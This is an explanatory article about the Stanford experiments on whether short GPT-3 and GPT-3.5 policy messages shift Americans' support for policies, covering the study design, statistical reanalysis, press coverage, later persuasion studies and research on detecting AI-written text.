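# The Stanford experiments on whether AI-written messages change minds on policy (Bai, Voelkel, Muldowney, Eichstaedt and Willer)

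## The question the study asked, and its path from preprint to journal

In late 2022, researchers at Stanford University ran three online experiments to test whether short AI-written political messages could change people's support for a policy. The 4,829 American participants rated a policy, read a short text and then rated the policy again. Some read an argument written by OpenAI's language models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, some read an argument by a member of the public, and a control group read a neutral text on an unrelated subject. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues reported that the AI-written messages raised support more than the neutral text did, on subjects that included an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. The gain was a few points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar overall to the gain from messages by members of the public.

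### Background

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in reply to an instruction. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Within a year, the model had drafted an opinion piece for *The Guardian* and news stories that most readers thought a person had written, according to *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The CSET team tested GPT-3 on six kinds of writing common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. Its longer texts tended to lose focus, and it drifted towards extreme views, so it did best when a skilled person wrote the instructions and edited the output. The Stanford team used two later versions, text-davinci-002 in the first experiment and text-davinci-003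 in the other two. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the project was under way, so most participants had probably never used a program of this kind.

The study measured persuasion with a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts. The groups therefore start out alike except for chance differences, and a later gap between them can be attributed to the texts. For example, average support for a carbon tax might rise from 50 to 54 among people who read an argument for it, and from 50 to 51 among people who read about the history of skiing. The argument would then account for three of the four points, because support rose one point without it.

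Many survey experiments ask for opinions only once, after the reading. Asking beforehand as well lets researchers account for the wide differences in people's starting views, which otherwise obscure a small effect. However, people who have just given one answer may stick to it to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results, with much greater precision when participants answered twice. A later replication with 13,163 American adults, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, found that asking twice slightly shrinks the measured effect, but not enough to outweigh the gain in precision. If that holds for the Stanford experiments, their figures slightly understate the messages' effect.

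Political messages seldom move people by more than a few points. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 professionally made ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people, with a car insurance commercial as the placebo. On average, the ads moved candidate ratings by 0.05 on a five-point scale, equivalent to a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved intended votes by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) drew on every test that 51 campaigns ran on one commercial platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and over 500,000 respondents. The average ad shifted vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points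 in the presidential race. These effects were measured straight after viewing. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact with voters during real elections and estimated that its average effect in general elections was zero.

One explanation for why many campaign messages fail is that voters stay loyal to their party whatever they hear. Broockman and Kalla found support for a different explanation when they tested 291 messages on more than 113,000 people during the 2020 presidential election. Voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about, which suggests that many messages fail because they add little to what people already know. If so, a message about a tax credit that few people have thought through should have more potential to persuade than another message about a famous politician. The advertising studies also concern candidates,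 and Coppock and colleagues point out that a vote may be harder to change than an opinion, so the results of those studies are only a rough benchmark for an experiment on policy support.

### Why the question was open

By 2022 several teams had studied how people respond to machine-written political text, but most of them asked readers what they thought of the text. A reader may find a message credible, or think it makes a strong case, without changing their opinion on the policy. Researchers have also found that when people rate one of two messages as more persuasive, it is the more effective one only slightly more than half the time.

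Much of the work on GPT-3 from this period is of that kind. In *Working With AI to Persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a curated set of GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages about COVID-19 with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Participants judged GPT-3's messages to be more effective and better argued. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a similar finding by Palmer and Spirling, whose readers rated GPT-3's political arguments as no less persuasive than human ones. Research on propaganda had the same gap. In a policy brief, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI, 2024) wrote that scholars had examined whether people find AI-generated news credible, whether they notice when it is false, and whether elected officials answer letters written by AI.

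Two earlier projects had gone further and looked at opinions, with different results. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, gave people news stories written by GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Readers were largely unable to tell the machine's text from a human's, but reading it did little to change their views on foreign policy. CSET found that the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3. People had picked those messages from the model's output, so the effect was partly due to human selection. It remained unclear whether a model could persuade without a human editor, and how it would compare with a person given the same task.

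The Stanford experiments addressed both points. One group of participants read messages that nobody had selected, and the human benchmark came from lay writers, survey participants whom the team paid to write a message. This benchmark is modest, because matching lay writers does not show that a model can match professionals such as speechwriters or campaign consultants. The team did not predict in advance whether AI or people would be more persuasive.

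### From preprint to article

The team preregistered the experiments on 14 November, 5 December and 24 December 2022, which means they published the research questions and analysis plan in advance. This makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Early in 2023 they posted a preprint, "Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade Humans on Political Issues", on OSF, an open research archive. A preprint is a paper made public before a journal has accepted it. Stanford's press coverage followed on 27 February 2023, and *Nature Communications* published the article on 1 July 2025.

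Hui "Max" Bai, Jan Voelkel, Johannes Eichstaedt and Robb Willer wrote the preprint. Bai was then a postdoctoral researcher in Stanford's Polarization and Social Change Lab, which Willer, a sociologist, directs. Shane Muldowney joined them as an author on the journal article. The total sample fell from 4,836 in the preprint to 4,829 in the article.

The study's central claim changed more than its numbers did between preprint and journal. One version of the preprint's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion*, presents the study as a test of whether GPT-3 "is capable of influencing the beliefs of humans", which until recently was thought to be something only other humans could do. Another version, in Bai, Voelkel and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues* (2023), names both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and replaces "beliefs"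 with "political attitudes". In the journal, the question is whether people can use LLMs "to create messages capable of influencing humans' political attitudes". This wording fits the experiments best, because the researchers chose the policy and the side to argue for, wrote the instruction and showed the model's text to readers. "Attitudes" is also more accurate than "beliefs", since the main measure was how much participants supported a policy, not what they thought was true about it.

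By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had long since replaced the models used in the experiments. The researchers therefore compared the GPT-3 texts with texts that GPT-4 produced on 8 November 2023. The language of the two sets was similar, so they inferred that the persuasive effects would persist with newer models. The inference is reasonable but limited, because it predicts a text's effect on readers from its language, a step that the earlier rating studies could not justify either. The comparison also gives no reason to think that newer models would be no more persuasive than the older ones. Only new experiments with readers could settle that, and other teams have since run them.

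### How the press reported it

The first publicity for the study included a claim that its design could not support. Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) reported that AI-generated messages were at least as persuasive as human ones "across all topics". The experiments covered six policies but compared AI messages with human ones on only two. For the other four, the team compared the AI message with a neutral text, which can show that the message worked but not how a person's message would have done. The same article lists five policies on which readers of the AI's messages became significantly more supportive, omitting the sixth, automatic voter registration. Neuroscience News reprinted the article with the "across all topics" sentence unchanged, and Phys.org republished the story on 2 March 2023 as *AI-generated arguments changed minds on controversial hot-button issues,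 according to study*.

The average participant moved only a few points, and the largest movements came from people who already leaned towards the policy. "Changed minds" is therefore a generous description, because it suggests that opponents were persuaded. Stanford HAI called the effects small but said they could be significant across a whole voting population. This assumes that people outside a survey would read such messages as attentively, and that the effect would last. Hewitt and colleagues expected the advertisements in their archive to have much smaller effects in the field than in the surveys that tested them.

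Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, written for Stanford's business school, covered the published article together with separate research by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants in that research all read the same message, which the researchers had prepared to argue against their position, and only the stated source varied. They were more open to the opposing argument when they believed that an AI had produced it. Walsh keeps the two projects separate, but the summary at the top of Stanford Report's reprint, *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, combines their findings and attributes them to "Stanford researchers". Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the participants in Willer's experiments knew they were reading an AI's arguments, when in fact they did not know who or what had written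 them.

### What the authors thought was at stake

In 2023 Bai told Stanford HAI that the findings "call for immediate consideration of regulations" on the use of AI in politics, and Willer said that "we should get out in front of these issues from the start". Bai was concerned about mass campaigns built on suspect information, lobbying, online comments, text messages that appear to come from a fellow citizen, and letters to the editors of influential newspapers. Most of these depend on volume and on the recipient's assumption that a person took the trouble to write, so a model only needs to write as well as an ordinary citizen. The comparison with lay writers therefore matters more here than one with professionals would.

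Both versions of the preprint's abstract included the call for regulation. The article's abstract instead ends by noting that AI makes it possible to produce persuasive political messages "quickly, cheaply, and at massive scale". Stanford Sociology's summary of the article similarly describes the effects as not huge and identifies the concerns as mass influence, impersonation and how to govern such communication.

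By November 2025 Willer was more measured about the danger, telling Walsh that shifts this small would not "destabilize society". He worried more about polarization, because the messages had moved existing supporters the most, and he thought foreign or domestic actors might flood social media with divisive AI-written campaigns during the 2026 midterm elections. The experiments only partly support this concern. If supporters of a policy move further than opponents do, the distance between them grows, even when both move in the same direction. But the finding about supporters comes from exploratory analyses, which are weaker evidence than the preregistered comparisons. The messages also argued for only one side, so the experiments did not test what happens when people see messages from both sides, as they would in an election campaign.

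## How the experiments worked and how far opinions moved

The three experiments used the same before-and-after design but differed in policies, model version, sample and range of texts.

### Procedure in Study 1

Study 1 was about a ban on smoking in public places. Participants first answered questions about the ban on scales from 0 to 100, and their support score was the average of their answers. The team excluded anyone who scored above 95, because they had almost no room to become more supportive. The average shift would probably be somewhat smaller in a whole population, which includes these firm supporters.

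The survey then randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

- **LLM:** a persuasive message by GPT-3 that nobody had selected
- **Human:** a persuasive message by a lay writer
- **Human-in-the-loop:** the message that another person had picked as the most persuasive of five by GPT-3
- **Control:** a neutral text, for example on the history of skiing

Immediately after reading, participants answered the policy questions again. As Willer told Walsh, "the only thing that varied was the content of the essays".

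The researchers gave GPT-3 a short instruction to write a message persuading readers to support the ban. They used 50 messages from each source so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad text. Each condition had roughly 300 people, so about six people read each message. That is enough to compare the sources, but far too few to tell which individual messages worked best.

The lay writers had a $100 prize as an incentive. They had to support the policy with a score of at least 60, as did the people who selected GPT-3's messages. Because the writers believed in what they were arguing for, their texts are a somewhat tougher comparison than texts by randomly chosen members of the public.

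### The three studies and their results

Study 2 repeated the four conditions with a politically balanced sample and a more divisive policy, a ban on assault weapons. Study 3 covered four more policies but used only the LLM and control conditions. The effects in the table are in points on the 0–100 scale, relative to the control condition.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Public smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave, automatic voter registration |
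| Participants | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
| Model | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) |
| Effect of LLM messages | 3.62 | 1.81 | 3.15 |
| Effect of human messages | 3.36 | 2.35 | Not tested |
| Effect of human-in-the-loop messages | 5.04 | 2.35 | Not tested |

The team estimated these effects with regression, a method that here compares people who started with similar levels of support. In its simplest form, the model is:

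support after reading = *a* + *b* × (1 for a persuasive message, 0 for the neutral text) + *c* × support before reading

The number *b* is the effect of the message. An effect of 3.62 means that people who read an AI message ended up 3.62 points more supportive, on average, than control participants who had started at the same level. Everyone could have moved by three or four points, or one reader in ten could have moved by 36 points while the rest did not move.

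The AI messages had half as large an effect in Study 2 as in Study 1, even though Study 2 used a newer model, GPT-3.5. The policy and the sample also changed, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-3.5 wrote less persuasive messages. The effect of the human messages fell too, from 3.36 to 2.35 points, which suggests that opinions on assault weapons were harder to move whoever wrote the message.

A later experiment fits this explanation. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, followed the Stanford design with 1,601 Americans and messages written by GPT-4o. They chose policies on which few people hold firm views, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the model was much newer and every participant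 read a persuasive message, so there was no control group that read a neutral text. Even so, the large shift suggests that the choice of policy can matter a great deal.

The Study 3 figure of 3.15 is an average over four policies, and the effect may have varied between them. It is therefore weak evidence of the effect on any single policy, such as automatic voter registration, which Stanford HAI left off its list of significant shifts.

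### Did human selection help?

AI messages picked by a person moved opinions more than unselected ones in both studies that tested them, by 1.42 points in Study 1 and 0.54 in Study 2. Pooling the two studies gave an estimated advantage of 0.94 points (*p* = 0.052), which narrowly missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The results are compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of nearly two points.

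A modest gain from selection would be expected if people are poor judges of which messages will persuade others, as research on message ratings suggests. The result also helps answer the question CSET's earlier experiment left open, by showing that GPT-3 could persuade readers without selection, though selection may improve the messages.

### Were AI and human messages equally persuasive?

In the preprint, Bai and colleagues wrote that the AI messages were "as persuasive as" those by lay people. In the journal article's abstract, they called them "similarly effective", which is more cautious and fits the data better.

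The comparison between AI and human messages included about 600 people in Study 1 and 1,008 in Study 2, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). In Study 1, the AI messages moved opinions 0.26 points more than the human messages, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) from -1.60 to 2.12. In Study 2, the AI messages moved opinions 0.52 points less, with an interval from -1.74 to 0.70.

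Both intervals include zero, so neither difference is statistically significant. This doesn't show that there was no difference, because a study with too few participants can miss a real one. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, writes that around half of scientific papers mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference.

In Study 2, the human messages raised support by 2.35 points. The interval for the difference between the AI and human messages runs from 1.74 points in favor of the human messages, about three quarters of their effect, to 0.70 points in favor of the AI messages.

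Combining the two studies narrows the range. The combined figures here are an original calculation from the published intervals, not a result reported by the Stanford team:

1. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. The standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, is therefore 0.95 points in Study 1 and 0.62 in Study 2.
2. Each study's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives 1.11 for Study 1 and 2.58 for Study 2. The more precise study counts for more.
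3. The weighted average of 0.26 and -0.52 is about -0.29 points, with a 95% interval from -1.31 to 0.73.

The best single estimate is that the AI messages were slightly less persuasive than the human ones, by less than a third of a point. This estimate is based on the assumption that the difference was the same for both policies and both models, which may not be true.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two things are practically equal. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and check whether the interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. The test conventionally uses a 90% interval, which here runs from about -1.14 to 0.57. The combined data therefore support equality within a margin of 1.5 points, but not within a margin of one point. A margin of 1.5 is generous, since the human messages moved people by only two or three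 points. Researchers should also choose the margin before seeing the data, so these two examples illustrate the precision of the data and are not a formal test.

#### What the Bayes factors add

The Stanford team also reported Bayes factors of 24.57 for Study 1 and 22.74 for Study 2 in favour of no difference. The first figure means that the Study 1 results were about 25 times more likely if there was no difference than under the alternative hypothesis. A Bayes factor over 10 is usually considered strong evidence.

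These figures are compatible with the wide confidence intervals because they measure something different. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) explains that a Bayes factor of this kind tests whether an effect is exactly zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it lies within a range around zero. The Bayes factor also depends on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis predicts. If that hypothesis predicts very large differences, a small observed difference will favour "no difference" over it, even when a modest real difference would explain the data just as well.

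Pawel and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this matters. Suppose that the alternative hypothesis expects differences centred on zero, in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. With an observed difference *d* and standard error *σ*, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference is:

BF = √(1 + *s*²/*σ*²) × exp(−½ × [*d*²/*σ*² − *d*²/(*σ*² + *s*²)])

Applying this formula to the published differences gives very different answers for different values of *s*:

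| Spread of differences expected under the alternative (*s*) | Bayes factor, Study 1 | Bayes factor, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 points | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 points | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 20 points | 20.3 | 22.7 |

Only the last row comes close to the reported figures, which suggests that the team's alternative hypothesis allowed for similarly large differences. A 20-point gap between two kinds of message would be extraordinary when the messages moved people by only two to five points. With a more realistic spread of 2 points, both Bayes factors fall below 3, the usual threshold for substantial evidence. The reported Bayes factors are good evidence against a large gap between AI and lay writers, but they provide little evidence either way about a gap of one point.

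### Who moved

In exploratory analyses, the effects were stronger among Democrats than among Republicans. In the LLM condition, they were also stronger among people who already favoured the policy, even though these people had less room to move up the scale. Stanford Sociology describes both patterns as consistent with earlier research on how identity and existing attitudes affect persuasion.

The study doesn't show whether Democrats moved further than Republicans because they are easier to persuade or because the messages were closer to their existing views. Every message argued for a policy, and Democrats are generally more favourable than Republicans to policies such as a carbon tax or an assault weapons ban. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show some participants arguments against the same policies.

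*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did randomise the direction of the argument, though with conversations instead of fixed texts. The 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. The researchers instructed the model to argue the liberal side in some conversations and the conservative side in others. Both moved people towards the side the model argued. Across all the conversations, including those where the model wasn't told to take a side, the effect was about six percentage points smaller when the model's position went against the participant's own party. The researchers had expected no such gap, and they want to see it replicated before treating it as established. If it holds, Stanford messages opposing a carbon tax might well have moved Republicans further than Democrats.

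Study 3's average of 3.15 points probably overstates the effect in a politically balanced group, because Democrats tended to move further and the sample included 809 Democrats but only 333 Republicans, though it matched the US population on gender, race and age. The error may be small. If Democrats moved two points further than Republicans, for example, the imbalance would raise the average among these partisans by about 0.4 points.

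### Other limits of the design

The team measured attitudes only immediately after reading, so the study cannot show how long the effect lasted. Later experiments with AI conversations suggest that much of it would fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 points after five to ten months. At the same rates, the 3.62-point effect in Study 1 would fall to about 1.4 points after a month and to half a point within a year. This is a rough guide, because the effect of a short text may fade faster or more slowly than that of a conversation.

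Participants who answer questions about a smoking ban, read an argument for it and then answer the same questions again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Some may have raised their scores to be helpful. The control group does not solve this problem, because a text about skiing gives no hint about which way to change their answers.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is small. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) varied how much they told survey participants about the researchers' aims and hypotheses. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear systems, summarises their findings as showing that the extra information had little impact on the results. The comparison between AI and human messages is also less vulnerable to this problem than the comparison with the control group, since both kinds of message gave readers the same hint.

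**Opponents.** Because the human messages came only from lay writers, the study offers no comparison with professional persuaders, whom later studies did test.

The AI messages were longer on average than the human ones, although Hölbling and colleagues class both as under 200 words. A longer message has room for more arguments, so the model may have been as persuasive as the lay writers partly because it wrote more. This hardly matters for judging the practical risk, because a model can easily write longer messages. It matters more for explaining why the messages worked. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which persuaders tried to influence people's quiz answers. The AI's messages were much longer there too, but word count no longer significantly explained the AI's advantage once the analysis included other features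 of the messages.

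## How readers saw the unseen authors, and how the texts differed

Few people who read the AI messages seem to have suspected that a machine wrote them. In Study 2, 94.4% of participants in the LLM condition attributed their message to some kind of human author, as did 94.7% of those who read a lay writer's message.

These figures show what readers assumed, not how well they could have detected AI text if they had been looking for it. The researchers did not tell participants who had written the messages, and few participants had likely used an AI chatbot by then. Greater familiarity with AI may not change the assumption much. In experiments on personal messages, which researchers described in The Conversation, heavy AI users, light users and non-users all tended to assume that a person had written the text when nobody told them otherwise.

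### What readers thought of the authors

Participants also rated their message's author on scales from 0 to 100. A positive number in the table means that the average rating was higher when AI wrote the message.

| How the author seemed | AI messages minus human messages |
|---|---|
| Well informed | +3.62 |
| Logical | +3.47 |
| Angry | -7.25 |
| Reliant on storytelling | -9.44 |

Compared with readers of the human messages, readers of the AI messages pictured a calmer person who told fewer stories, and these were the widest gaps. They also pictured someone slightly better informed and more logical. The team found no difference in how warm, moral, creative or authentic the authors seemed.

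Readers also rated the AI messages' authors as smarter and less unique, but the evidence for both differences weakened after the team corrected for multiple tests. The correction is needed because comparing two identical groups on 20 traits, at the usual 0.05 threshold, would produce on average about one "significant" difference by chance. The preprint's abstract had listed "unique" alongside the differences that had stronger evidence.

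### Seeming factual and being accurate

In this study, "more logical and factual" describes readers' impressions of the person they imagined had written a message. Nobody checked whether the messages were accurate, so an invented statistic could have raised an author's rating as much as a real one. Stanford HAI obscured this in 2023 by reporting that participants had described the texts, and that AI "ranked consistently as more factual and logical".

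A later paper, *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better*, reports four experiments comparing messages by GPT-4o with messages by lay writers. Readers thought the AI messages were more truthful and easier to read, although the human messages were objectively easier. The same pattern appeared when the researchers matched the arguments in the two sets, so wording alone can apparently make a case seem truer.

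Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, asked 214 people to rate posts from before 2020 and AI rewrites of them. Rewriting had no detectable effect on trust overall. The largest shift in ratings came from an instruction to make the post more exciting and add an idea missing from the original. Readers found these versions more trustworthy, even though the human author had neither supplied nor verified the new idea. Because the instruction combined two changes, the added idea may not explain the whole increase.

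### Did these impressions explain the persuasion?

The Stanford team used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a message's effect ran through readers' impressions of its author. The method has three steps, shown here for the impression that the author used facts and evidence:

1. Estimate how much the source of the message changes the impression. Suppose readers rate the authors of AI messages 4 points higher for their use of facts and evidence.
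2. Compare people who read the same kind of message and started with the same level of support. Suppose that each extra point on the facts rating goes with 0.1 points more support after reading.
3. Multiply the two numbers. The indirect effect is 4 × 0.1 = 0.40 points.

The 4 and the 0.1 are invented for illustration, but the result matches the team's estimate that perceived use of facts and evidence gave the AI messages an advantage of 0.40 points over the human ones. Perceived originality favoured the human messages, with an indirect effect of -0.72 points.

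The overall difference between two kinds of message is the sum of all the indirect effects and a direct effect, which covers everything the researchers did not measure:

overall difference = direct effect + indirect effect 1 + indirect effect 2 + …

Two messages can therefore be about equally persuasive for different reasons. The two indirect effects add up to -0.32 points, which is smaller in size than either effect alone. The sum is only a rough guide because impressions overlap, so a reader who finds an author factual may also find them original. A gap of that size would be too small for the Stanford experiments to detect.

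*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports that the model DeepSeek v3 was about as good as paid human persuaders at getting quiz takers to choose a given answer. Five features of its language together had an indirect effect of 3.24 percentage points in its favour, but the direct effect was -4.58 points, so something the researchers had not measured apparently worked against the model. This analysis was exploratory, and the human persuaders came from an earlier experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

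Bai and colleagues urge caution about reading their mediation results as cause and effect. They randomly assigned the messages but could not do the same with readers' impressions of the authors. Being persuaded by a message may lead a reader to credit its author with good evidence, rather than the reverse. Clear writing could also raise both the author's rating and support for the policy, without either affecting the other.

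A further weakness of the originality result is that an indirect effect depends on a difference in the impression itself, and the difference in how "unique" the authors seemed was among those that weakened after correction. Readers also rated the AI and human authors as about equally creative.

Participants rated how the authors seemed to them, and a statistical model linked those ratings to persuasion. Accounts of the study for a general audience tend to miss this distinction. Walsh, for example, writes that participants attributed the power of the human messages to narrative and personal experience. The article's abstract reports only that the persuasiveness of the human messages "was associated with" seeing the author as unique and original, and it doesn't mention storytelling. To test for causation, researchers could show people the same argument with and without statistics, changing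 nothing else.

### What the word counts measured

The team also analysed 200 of the messages with software that counts words by category. Two of the software's summary scores run from 0 to 100.

| Average per message | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic language score | 82.8 | 58.9 |
| Authenticity score | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Length in words | 237 | 200 |

The AI messages almost never used "I". Compared with the human messages, they used "we" more often and contained fewer negations such as "not" and "never". They averaged more than 200 words, although Hölbling and colleagues had classed them as under that limit.

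The two scores measure less than their names suggest. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, used scores with the same names from a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). They describe the analytic score as a metric of "logical, formal, and analytical thinking" and the authenticity score as "perceived honesty, genuineness". LIWC matches words against a dictionary and combines the counts, so it cannot follow an argument or check a fact. Articles and prepositions raise the analytic score, while pronouns and negations lower it.

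For example, "The ban led to a reduction in the rate of asthma in the city" would score as more analytic than "I don't think we should have to breathe it," and would get the same score even if it were false. A message that argues for a policy without mentioning the writer's own life will tend to get a low authenticity score, whoever wrote it, so a low score is not evidence of dishonesty.

The readers' ratings confirm that the scores differ from human judgements. The human messages scored four times as high on authenticity as the AI messages, but readers rated the human writers no more authentic than the AI.

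### Whether the pattern held with newer models

Most of the differences in style have reappeared in studies of later models. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4's text was more analytic, and humans used "I" and related words more often. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) also found higher analytic scores in AI-written essays. People were more likely to argue from personal experience, while the AI essays were more likely to contain arguments based on statistics and logic. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants wrote about policy risks with AI suggestions. The largest difference in style between their own text and the suggestions they accepted was that their own text used first-person pronouns more often.

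*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) is the closest test of the same scores. It compares donation appeals of up to 280 characters by GPT-4.5 with appeals by writers trained in behavioural science and by lay writers competing for a bonus. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

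| GPT-4.5 compared with | Trained writers | Lay writers |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic language | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Authenticity score | -0.35 | -0.40 |
| Reading ease | -1.60 | -1.56 |
| Positive tone | 1.22 | 1.03 |

The analytic and authenticity scores differed in the same direction as in the Stanford messages. The gap in reading ease was much larger, and the human writers' appeals were easier to read. The AI appeals still raised slightly more money in the second experiment, where participants gave them 13.3% of a small bonus, against 10.5% for the lay writers' appeals. Caffier and colleagues note that their text analysis is descriptive and can't show which features, if any, caused the difference in donations.

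The newer results on emotion fit less well with Stanford's. Stanford's readers associated the AI messages with a dispassionate author, while GPT-4.5's appeals were more emotional and used more moral language than the human ones. AI writing therefore doesn't always have a cool tone, and the task probably explains part of the difference, since the instructions for the appeals allowed emotionally engaging language.

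A confident tone may matter more than a calm one. In the quiz experiment, the researchers counted "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them more often than the human persuaders did. When the analysis included five language features at once, only maximizers had a significant indirect effect, about 1.4 percentage points of an overall advantage of nearly eight. It is also easy to sound confident about a false claim. The researchers warn that they counted the words without considering context and that maximizers may stand in for some other feature of the text.

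### Why the differences did not give the AI away

The AI messages almost never used "I", which any reader could have noticed, yet readers' guesses about authorship were almost identical for AI and human messages. This was partly because nothing prompted them to think about AI, and partly because people tend to be poor at recognizing AI-written text even when asked to.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether people or AI had written personal profiles for job, dating and accommodation sites. In the main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much. Participants shared a set of rules, such as treating first-person language and family topics as signs of a human author, but these features were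 about equally common in human and AI profiles.

Treating the first person as a sign of a human writer would have worked on the Stanford messages, but it failed on the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied. A profile is about its writer, so a model imitating one naturally uses "I", but it has less reason to do so when arguing for a carbon tax. A campaign could remove this clue by instructing the model to write as a concerned parent, for example. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI profiles to match readers' ideas of human writing, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

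Later results vary with the reader and the setting. After debating GPT-4, about three in four of Salvi and colleagues' participants correctly said their opponent was an AI. But participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not distinguish human-written news from the output of any of six models, and Joos and colleagues' readers answered correctly about 49% of the time. In earlier research reviewed in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised accuracy to only about 55%, although people who use AI for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Together with the findings on personal messages, these results suggest that experienced users may be able to recognise AI text when asked but don't usually look for it.

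Software is now far better at telling AI-written text from human writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested AI models and specialised detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. This ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly identified who wrote the prose only 55% of the time.

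Political messages can be harder to classify than these figures imply. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), which used an earlier version of Pangram, notes that accuracy varies with length and genre and that the detector works best on texts of more than 100 words. The Stanford messages would be long enough, but many social media posts would not. Editing also makes detection harder. In Desai and colleagues' smaller sample, the best models correctly labelled only about 80% of texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose.

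## What later experiments confirmed and overtook

Later experiments confirmed that a short AI-written message can shift opinions about as much as one written by a person. In live text conversations, however, newer models have been more persuasive than members of the public, professional canvassers and champion debaters.

### An earlier test with real propaganda

The Stanford study was among the first to measure whether an LLM's writing changed opinions, but Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had collected similar data about a year earlier. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), they surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns, which investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They gave the model a sentence or two stating the original's main point, plus three unrelated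 propaganda articles as examples of style.

Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main point. Agreement was 43.5% among people who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% among people who read the original propaganda. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement about 83% as much as the originals did.

The rise of 19 percentage points can't be compared directly with the two to four points in the Stanford experiments, because the two teams measured different things. Goldstein and colleagues counted the people who agreed with a claim, while the Stanford team averaged how far everyone moved along a scale. The claims in Goldstein's study were also about matters of fact, such as whether Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Few readers would have known whether that was true, and an article reporting it gave them a reason to believe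 it. Most Americans already have a view on an assault weapons ban, and a single new fact is less likely to change it.

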